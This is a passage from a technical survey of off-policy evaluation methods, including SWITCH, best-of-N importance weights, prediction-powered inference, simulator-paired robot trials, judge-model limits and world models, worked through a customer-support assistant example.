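The rule for choosing $\tau$ guards against this by assuming that the model's error on those actions is as large as possible. For B, that means a squared bias of up to $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The variance of importance sampling is $6.31/n$, which falls below 0.81 once the log has about eight records, so SWITCH would normally keep the real outcomes. But if the weights varied as much as those of the five-step trajectories, the variance at 10,000 records could be far above 1, and SWITCH would use the model. This can reduce the average squared error, but the estimate could still be well above the true value.

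The case for using a model at all becomes clearer from a lower limit on the error of *any* estimator, which Wang and colleagues prove. If requests vary so much that the same one almost never recurs, and the designers assume only limits on the average reward and its noise, then for a large enough log the worst-case mean squared error is at least

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[W^2\sigma^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[W^2R_{\max}^2]}{700\,n},$$

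where $\sigma^2$ and $R_{\max}$ are now the assumed limits on outcome variance and average reward. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator match this rate up to a constant factor, so in the worst case no cleverer method can escape the squared weights. The constant is large. For weights like the support assistant's at 10,000 requests, the formula only rules out a typical error below about 0.002, while importance sampling has a standard error of 0.025. The result therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement when the reward model is good.

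On ten classification datasets, SWITCH with a doubly robust correction for the low-weight actions had smaller errors overall than the standard methods, and its advantage grew when the researchers added noise to the rewards. MAGIC tended to use the model alone, which they attribute to underestimating the model's bias. They bound the mean squared error, but a certificate would need high-probability bounds for SWITCH, which they leave to future work.

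### Best-of-N without action probabilities

A company that uses a language model through an online service often can't see the probability of each response, so it can't compute importance weights in the usual way. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid the problem for best-of-$N$ policies. If no two different responses have the same score, a response's weight depends only on its rank:

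$$W = \frac{F^N - (F^-)^N}{F - F^-},$$

where $F$ is the chance that a fresh response scores no higher than the logged one and $F^-$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. For the support assistant with $N = 45$, answer B has $F = 1$ and $F^- = 0.95$, which gives a weight of 18, as before.

The designers estimate these ranks by drawing extra responses to each prompt and scoring them, without collecting more real outcomes. The estimated weight is correct on average even with few extra responses, so chance errors in the ranks add noise to the doubly robust estimate but no product bias. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal on large logs even if the reward model is wrong, so the usual 95% interval should then contain the true value about 95% of the time.

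They tested this by raising the predicted rewards of some rare, poor actions by 0.4. The scoring function also favoured those actions, so best-of-$N$ chose them more often as $N$ grew. Over 300 repetitions with 4,096 logged outcomes each, the results were:

| $N$ | Method | Absolute bias | Interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Reward model alone | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Importance sampling | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
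| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Reward model alone | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Importance sampling | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The correction almost eliminated the bias. At $N = 256$, where the policy relied heavily on actions the model overrated, the doubly robust interval was wider than the importance-sampling one because the wrong model added variance. Its coverage was still close to the intended level.

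Coverage was worse with real language models. Schweisthal and colleagues used 3,973 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, revealing whether one response to each was correct. They combined three language models with two scoring models, called OASST and Skywork. At $N = 256$, a response that outscores 99% of others has a weight of about 20, while one that outscores 90% has a weight of practically zero. The effective sample size fell to about 25. Over 500 repetitions, the nominal 95% intervals performed as follows:

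| Scoring model and language model | Width, importance sampling | Coverage | Width, doubly robust | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma | 0.625 | 93.2% | 0.364 | 90.2% |
| OASST, Llama | 0.703 | 93.4% | 0.280 | 88.0% |
| Skywork, Gemma | 0.704 | 95.4% | 0.252 | 89.2% |
| OASST, Qwen | 0.726 | 94.2% | 0.225 | 85.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen | 0.727 | 92.6% | 0.168 | 77.6% |
| Skywork, Llama | 0.737 | 92.2% | 0.134 | 75.4% |

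The narrower doubly robust intervals generally had lower coverage. One likely reason is that large corrections are rare when the reward model is usually right, so a log may contain none. The estimate is then close to the model's prediction, and the interval is too narrow. In all six cases, choosing the method with the smallest root mean squared error would have meant choosing the reward model alone, whose intervals never contained the true value.

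The low coverage also affected the choice of $N$. Schweisthal and colleagues propose choosing the $N$ with the highest lower bound on the improvement over a single response, and keeping $N = 1$ if no bound is above zero. The bounds are adjusted for comparing several values of $N$, and on large logs the rule should choose a harmful one at most about 5% of the time. For Qwen with the OASST scores, a single response was best, but the rule still chose a harmful $N$ in 14% of 100 repetitions with the doubly robust estimator, compared with 1% with importance sampling. Choosing the $N$ with the highest doubly robust estimate, without accounting for uncertainty, was harmful in 73%.

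A finite-sample bound would control this error rate on a log of any size, but it would need far more data. At $N = 256$, weights can reach 256, so with 3,973 outcomes the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone would subtract about 0.55 from an importance-sampling estimate of accuracy. At $N = 8$, it would subtract less than 0.02.

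## Combining simulation with real outcomes

The doubly robust estimator needs importance weights because its real outcomes come from the old policy. If the designers can try the new policy on a few real cases, every weight is 1 and the extreme variance disappears. *Prediction-powered inference* uses such a small trial to correct many simulated or predicted outcomes.

### The rectifier

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from two random samples of the same population. Each of the $n$ cases in the first has a real outcome $Y_i$ and a prediction $f_i$. Each of the $N$ cases in the second has only a prediction $\tilde f_j$. The estimate of the average outcome is

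$$\hat V_{\text{PP}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is a direct estimate. The second is the *rectifier*, the average gap between real and predicted outcomes on the paired cases. The sum is unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are, as long as nobody fitted them to the outcomes in the trial.

Suppose the support designers send 200 requests to the new policy. The reward model predicts a success rate of 78%, but the assistant resolves only 84 of the requests, or 42%. The rectifier is then about −0.36, and the estimate falls to 0.42.

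The designers hardly need the predictions in this example. With 84 successes in 200 requests, an exact 95% upper bound on the new policy's success rate is about 0.48, well below the old policy's 0.59. If B really solved 80% of problems, the new policy, which still gives A to one request in ten, would solve 78%. The trial would then produce about 156 successes and a lower bound of about 0.73, enough to justify the switch. A trial of the bad policy would solve about 34 fewer problems than the old policy would have. Predictions become more useful when real trials are harder to run, as they are with robots or patients.

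### The floor under the variance

The two samples are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{PP}}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

More simulation shrinks only the second term. The first term sets a minimum that depends on the number of real trials and on how well the predictions follow the real outcomes from case to case.

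A constant error doesn't raise the floor, because subtracting a constant leaves a variance unchanged. A prediction that is always 0.36 too high works as well as one that is right on average. The floor depends on how well the prediction distinguishes cases that will succeed from those that will fail. The support assistant's reward model hardly does this, since it gives every B the same score. With this model, $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)$ is 0.254, slightly more than the variance of the real outcomes alone, which is 0.244.

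A simulated customer might do better. Suppose that a language model reads each conversation and reports whether the problem was solved. It reports success whenever the real customer's problem was solved, but also in 62% of the other cases, so its success rate is 0.78 as well. Its correlation with the real outcomes is 0.45. With 200 real outcomes, whose average has a standard error of 0.035 by itself, the standard errors are:

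| Additional simulated requests | Plain estimate | Tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The last 990,000 simulations gain almost nothing. To halve the standard error, the designers would need about 600 more real trials.

The tuned column uses an improvement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, who multiply the predictions by a coefficient $\lambda$:

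$$\hat V_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average real outcome, $\bar f_n$ the average prediction on the paired cases and $\bar f_N$ the average on the others. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain estimate, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the predictions. Written this way, the formula shows how little simulation can contribute. If the real trials happened to get easier cases than usual, the predictions reveal this and the estimate comes down a little.

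When real and predicted outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the plain method has $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. This exceeds $\sigma^2$ when $\rho$ is below 0.5, so the plain estimate is then worse than the real data alone, even with unlimited simulation. When $N$ is very large, the best coefficient on $f$ is $\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)/\operatorname{Var}(f)$, which reduces the variance to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original, even if the real and predicted outcomes have different variances. With the simulated customer, the coefficient is 0.54 and the fraction is 0.80, so 200 real outcomes combined with simulation give about the same precision as 250 real outcomes alone.

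In practice the designers have to estimate the coefficient $\lambda$. If they estimate it from the same outcomes, the interval is only approximately valid, and only when the trial is reasonably large. For a certificate, they can fix $\lambda$ in advance and use bounds that hold at any sample size. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues give one such construction, which divides the permitted error between an interval for the rectifier and an interval for the average prediction, then adds the two intervals.

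### Paired robot trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robot arms. Researchers commonly test a robot policy in only 20 to 40 real trials, which is too few for a narrow confidence interval. The paper's method, SureSim, repeats each real trial in a simulator with a matching object in a matching position, then adds many trials in simulation only.

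The method turns each case into a single number. A case without a real trial contributes its simulated score. A case with a real trial contributes its simulated score plus $(n+N)/n$ times the difference between its real and simulated scores (real minus simulated), where the factor makes up for the cases without a real trial. The average of these numbers is a version of the prediction-powered estimate, and a betting method like the one described earlier turns them into an interval. The guarantee requires only random sampling and scores within a known range, so it holds even for small trials.

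The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They took about 2,100 more objects from an existing repository. A trial scored 0 if the robot failed to grasp the object, 1 if it completed the task, and a value in between for partial success. To make the simulated scores more predictive, the researchers averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a small square around each real position.

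They tested two policies. The first had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the test was whether it could handle other objects. The second, $\pi_0$, is a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. Each experiment used 60 paired evaluations and 90% intervals:

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
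|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulations reduced the average width from 0.187 to 0.16. Each real score was the average of five attempts with one object, so the 60 pairs represent 300 runs of the robot. Simulation removed about half of the variance, which in a large sample would save nearly half of the real trials. The actual saving was smaller, partly because the guarantee has to hold with only 60 pairs.

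The third experiment left out the hardest starting position, and the robot nearly always succeeded, with an average score of 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation. The simulator didn't help despite these close averages, because it couldn't predict which of the few real trials would go wrong. It was useful for the tomato policy, even though its average there was further off in relative terms, at 0.19 against 0.25 in reality.

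Badithela and colleagues also tested an earlier method that tunes the coefficient and estimates the remaining variance from the same small sample. On artificial data with a high correlation, its intervals were sometimes narrower than SureSim's, but in those cases they missed the true mean too often. The misses became more frequent as the amount of simulation grew. Someone using the method on a real robot could not tell that this was happening.

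SureSim's guarantee requires the paired and simulated cases to come from the same population, which was only roughly true here. For $\pi_0$ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the repository's objects. The corrected estimate would therefore be about 0.05 below the average real score of 0.825. The repository's objects may be harder. If so, the interval would describe a different mixture of objects from the one on the researchers' table, and the guarantee would not apply to the real objects.

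The real trials in SureSim ran the target policy itself, so the method is not off-policy evaluation. It shortens a supervised trial, but it doesn't help designers who need a certificate before the policy first acts.

### How much a judge can save

Language-model developers face the same choice between a few expensive real grades and many cheap ones from a judge model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of real grades needed by more than half, however many cheap grades the developers collect.

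The theorem covers grades of 0 or 1, but the limit holds in a slightly weaker form when the judge gives scores in between. The reasoning starts from the tuned estimate, which is essentially the best unbiased one. It divides the number of real grades needed by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so cutting that number by more than half would require $\rho^2$ above one half, or a correlation above 0.71. A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the evaluated model can't reach that correlation.

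Suppose a model and a judge answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 100 wrong, and the judge flags every answer that differs from its own. In a favourable case, the two are never wrong on the same question. The judge then flags all 100 of the model's mistakes, but it also flags 100 correct answers, so half of its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation between flags and mistakes is 0.44, and each real grade is worth 1.8 grades used without the judge. If the two made their mistakes independently, it would be worth about 1.6.

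In experiments on two standard benchmarks, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. This suggests that savings will be small for new models, which developers most want to test and which may be better than any available judge. The limit does not apply when the judge is clearly better than the model or has evidence the model lacked, such as the customer's next message.

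Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can agree with real grades most of the time and still misestimate a model's success rate. At 85% agreement, the estimate can be too high or too low by 15 percentage points. This error can reverse a ranking. If several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong, the best model disagrees with the judge most often and so gets the lowest score.

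A judge may reduce the number of real grades needed by more when it helps choose which cases receive them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers developers who want to know whether an update has made a model worse. Where the old and new versions give the same output, the difference in their grades is zero, so those cases need no real grade. If only 5% of outputs differ, the developers need about a twentieth as many grades. Among the cases that differ, the judge can direct grading towards those that look suspicious. A biased judge makes the grading less efficient, but the bound stays valid if every differing case keeps some minimum chance of selection and the developers decide whether to grade it before they see its real grade.

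Robot testers can select real trials in a similar way. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), testers favoured scenes where a learned model predicted trouble, then reweighted 50 real episodes to represent ordinary scenes, which gave an effective sample size of about 12. That figure is too low if the scenes they favoured contain most of the failures, because those scenes are the informative ones. The testers computed confidence intervals by resampling the 50 episodes and did not account for uncertainty in the learned model or in their choice of its threshold.

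### When only the old policy has run

Mandyam and colleagues try to get the benefit of simulation without any real trials of the new policy. Their method for the average over all patients or episodes, DR-PPI, splits the log as in the previous section and averages two estimates. Each one runs the new policy in a simulator fitted to one half and uses the other half for the correction:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde J_i + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\big(W_jJ_j - \bar J_j\big).$$

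Here $\tilde J_i$ is the return of a simulated episode, and $J_j$ is the return of logged episode $j$, which has importance weight $W_j$. The last term, $\bar J_j$, is the simulator's average return for the new policy starting from the same situation as logged episode $j$.

The formula resembles the doubly robust one, but the weight multiplies the whole real return instead of the simulator's error. The simulator can therefore remove only the variation that comes from different starting situations. When every episode starts in the same way, the two simulated averages cancel and leave plain importance sampling. This happens in the support example, where every request has a predicted success rate of 0.78 under the new policy:

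$$0.78 + \overline{WR} - 0.78 = \overline{WR}.$$

Mandyam and colleagues tested the method in four domains: a shop that decides how much stock to order, simulated sepsis patients, the HalfCheetah running task, and hospital records of patients who received potassium. The 95% intervals had these widths:

| Domain | True value | Simulator alone | Importance sampling | DR-PPI | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
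| Inventory | −428.51 | −100.53 | 1,929.70 | 1,918.38 | 54.66 (missed) |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | −0.40 | 1.58 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,975.75 | 1,423.57 | 281.88 | 281.81 | 151.93 (missed) |
| Potassium | 0.746 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) |

The last column shows the intervals that result from adding synthetic episodes to the log and treating them as real. These intervals are narrow, but they still contain the simulator's error. In the inventory task, the pooled interval ran from −808 to −754 and missed the true value by more than 300. The simulator alone was also off by more than 300, in the other direction.

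DR-PPI's intervals contained the true values. They were clearly narrower than importance sampling's only for the sepsis patients, where the difference was about a quarter. The gain was less than 1% in the inventory task and practically zero in HalfCheetah and for the potassium patients. In those last two domains, bootstrap intervals from importance sampling were slightly narrower than DR-PPI's. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to deterministic motion in HalfCheetah and a poor simulator for the potassium patients.

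Ordinary doubly robust intervals were far worse in these two domains. They were about $10^{31}$ wide for HalfCheetah, where the true value was about 2,000, and about $10^{21}$ wide for potassium, where it was about 0.75. Mandyam and colleagues explain that deep Q-learning, which they used to fit the Q-function, failed to find an accurate one. The fitted model was bad enough to make the corrected estimate useless.

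Mandyam and colleagues recommend that designers compute both the bootstrap importance-sampling interval and the DR-PPI interval and use the narrower one. This is risky for two reasons. Each interval may miss the true value 5% of the time, so the narrower one could miss it up to 10% of the time. An interval is also often narrow because its variance was underestimated. Allowing each interval a 2.5% error rate would fix the first problem but not the second.

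Their other method, CP-Gen, estimates the value for one starting situation, such as a patient's condition on admission. It adapts *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a range for the next one. For each logged episode, the simulator generates episodes from the same start under the old policy, and the method records the differences between the real and simulated returns. It reweights these differences towards the new policy, takes the range containing the middle 95% of them, and adds that range to the simulator's estimate.

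The weight for each difference is the product of the ratios for the real and simulated episodes, so it can be even more extreme than an ordinary importance weight. Two episodes rarely share exactly the same start and difference, so CP-Gen averages the weights over nearby ones. The theory allows for some loss of coverage from this averaging, including a term that grows very quickly as the neighbourhood shrinks. For the potassium patients, whose condition the method describes with 20 numbers, halving the radius of the neighbourhood of starting situations multiplies that term by about a billion.

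Another limitation is that the theorem covers the difference for a new pair of episodes, while the designers want to know the value of a policy, which depends on the *average* difference. Suppose that 99 of 100 differences are close to zero and the other is −1,000. A range close to zero contains 99% of the differences but not their average, which is about −10. This would be a serious omission in medicine, where rare disasters matter.

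CP-Gen's example interval for HalfCheetah was 40 wide and contained the true value of 1,990. An earlier conformal method gave an interval from 1,750 to 1,940. The paper marks this interval as covering the true value, but 1,990 lies outside it. In the inventory task, CP-Gen's interval was 5,532 wide, around a true value of −413.

DR-PPI's intervals covered the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated datasets, and CP-Gen's in 92% to 98%. There were 25 repetitions for HalfCheetah and 50 for each of the other domains, so one miss changes coverage by four or two percentage points. The tests therefore could not reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 90%. DR-PPI's guarantee applies only as the log and the number of simulated episodes grow without limit. Mandyam and colleagues say large weights sometimes need to be capped, but the guarantee does not account for the bias this introduces.

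Both methods need correct logging probabilities. In the inventory task, the old policy chose each of 11 order sizes with probability 0.091. Mandyam and colleagues raised five of these probabilities and lowered five others by the same amount:

| Error in each probability | CP-Gen coverage | DR-PPI coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.005 | 92% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 82% |
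| 0.03 | 80% | 72% |

An error of 0.01, about 11% of the true probability, seems easy to make with real doctors or customers. Over the 20 steps of an episode, such errors can change a weight by a factor of up to about ten.

### World models and real robots

Several groups published learned simulators for robots in 2026 and compared them with real trials. These *world models* generate video of what would happen after each action. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines a world model's quality for evaluating policies as the correlation between the policies' success rates in the model and in reality.

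Success rates predicted with a world model can correlate strongly with real ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six general-purpose policies over 90 sessions each. The world model generated a video from the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 labeled the video a success or failure. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and ranked the policies in almost the same order.

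That correlation is good evidence for using the model to choose among similar policies. It doesn't bound any policy's success rate, because a model that overrated every policy by 20 percentage points would have a correlation of exactly 1. It also differs from the correlation in prediction-powered inference, which is computed across individual trials of a single policy. One could compute a rectifier and an interval from the 90 paired sessions for each policy to show how many real trials the world model can save.

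World models do sometimes overrate policies. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), policies made more progress on their tasks in both of the world models tested than on a real robot, though five real runs for each task and policy were too few to measure the size of the error precisely. *DreamTrue* (2026) found one reason for overrating, which is that existing world models often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. That comparison used a physics simulator in place of a real robot. The average error of *DreamTrue*'s improved model was only 0.4 percentage points because overestimates and underestimates cancelled, but the model was off by 7 points for a typical combination of task, policy and difficulty.

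The agreement can also depend on technical settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) let three policies react to generated video on 17 tasks. When each piece of video was generated in only two steps, which is faster, models trained to predict how a scene develops still ranked the policies correctly, but models trained only to reconstruct images no longer did.

Other checks use real observations without measuring success. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) took 192 single steps from 15 episodes with a real robot arm and compared numerical features of the predicted next image with those of the real one. Such a test can reveal where a model is inaccurate, but using it to estimate a policy's success rate would require knowing how errors in single images add up over a whole task.

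### Errors in the real outcomes

The rectifier moves the estimate towards the outcomes that the designers record as real. If the support desk closes 10% of unsolved requests and counts them as solved, the corrected estimate for the new policy approaches 0.48 as the trial grows, instead of the true value of 0.42.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulated errors in the trusted labels used by a method closely related to prediction-powered inference. With these errors, the 95% intervals never covered the true value in any of three scenarios. Using only the labels confirmed by a further check restored coverage to between 94% and 96%, but meant discarding the rest.

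Predictions can sometimes be corrected without any trusted labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines at least three imperfect measurements of each case and infers their error rates from how often they agree. The method assumes that the measurements' errors are independent after accounting for known features of the case, such as its difficulty. The paper recommends using real labels when this assumption is doubtful and people can collect them. The assumption would fail for the support assistant, because three raters who all like long explanations would agree that B had solved the problem even when it had not.
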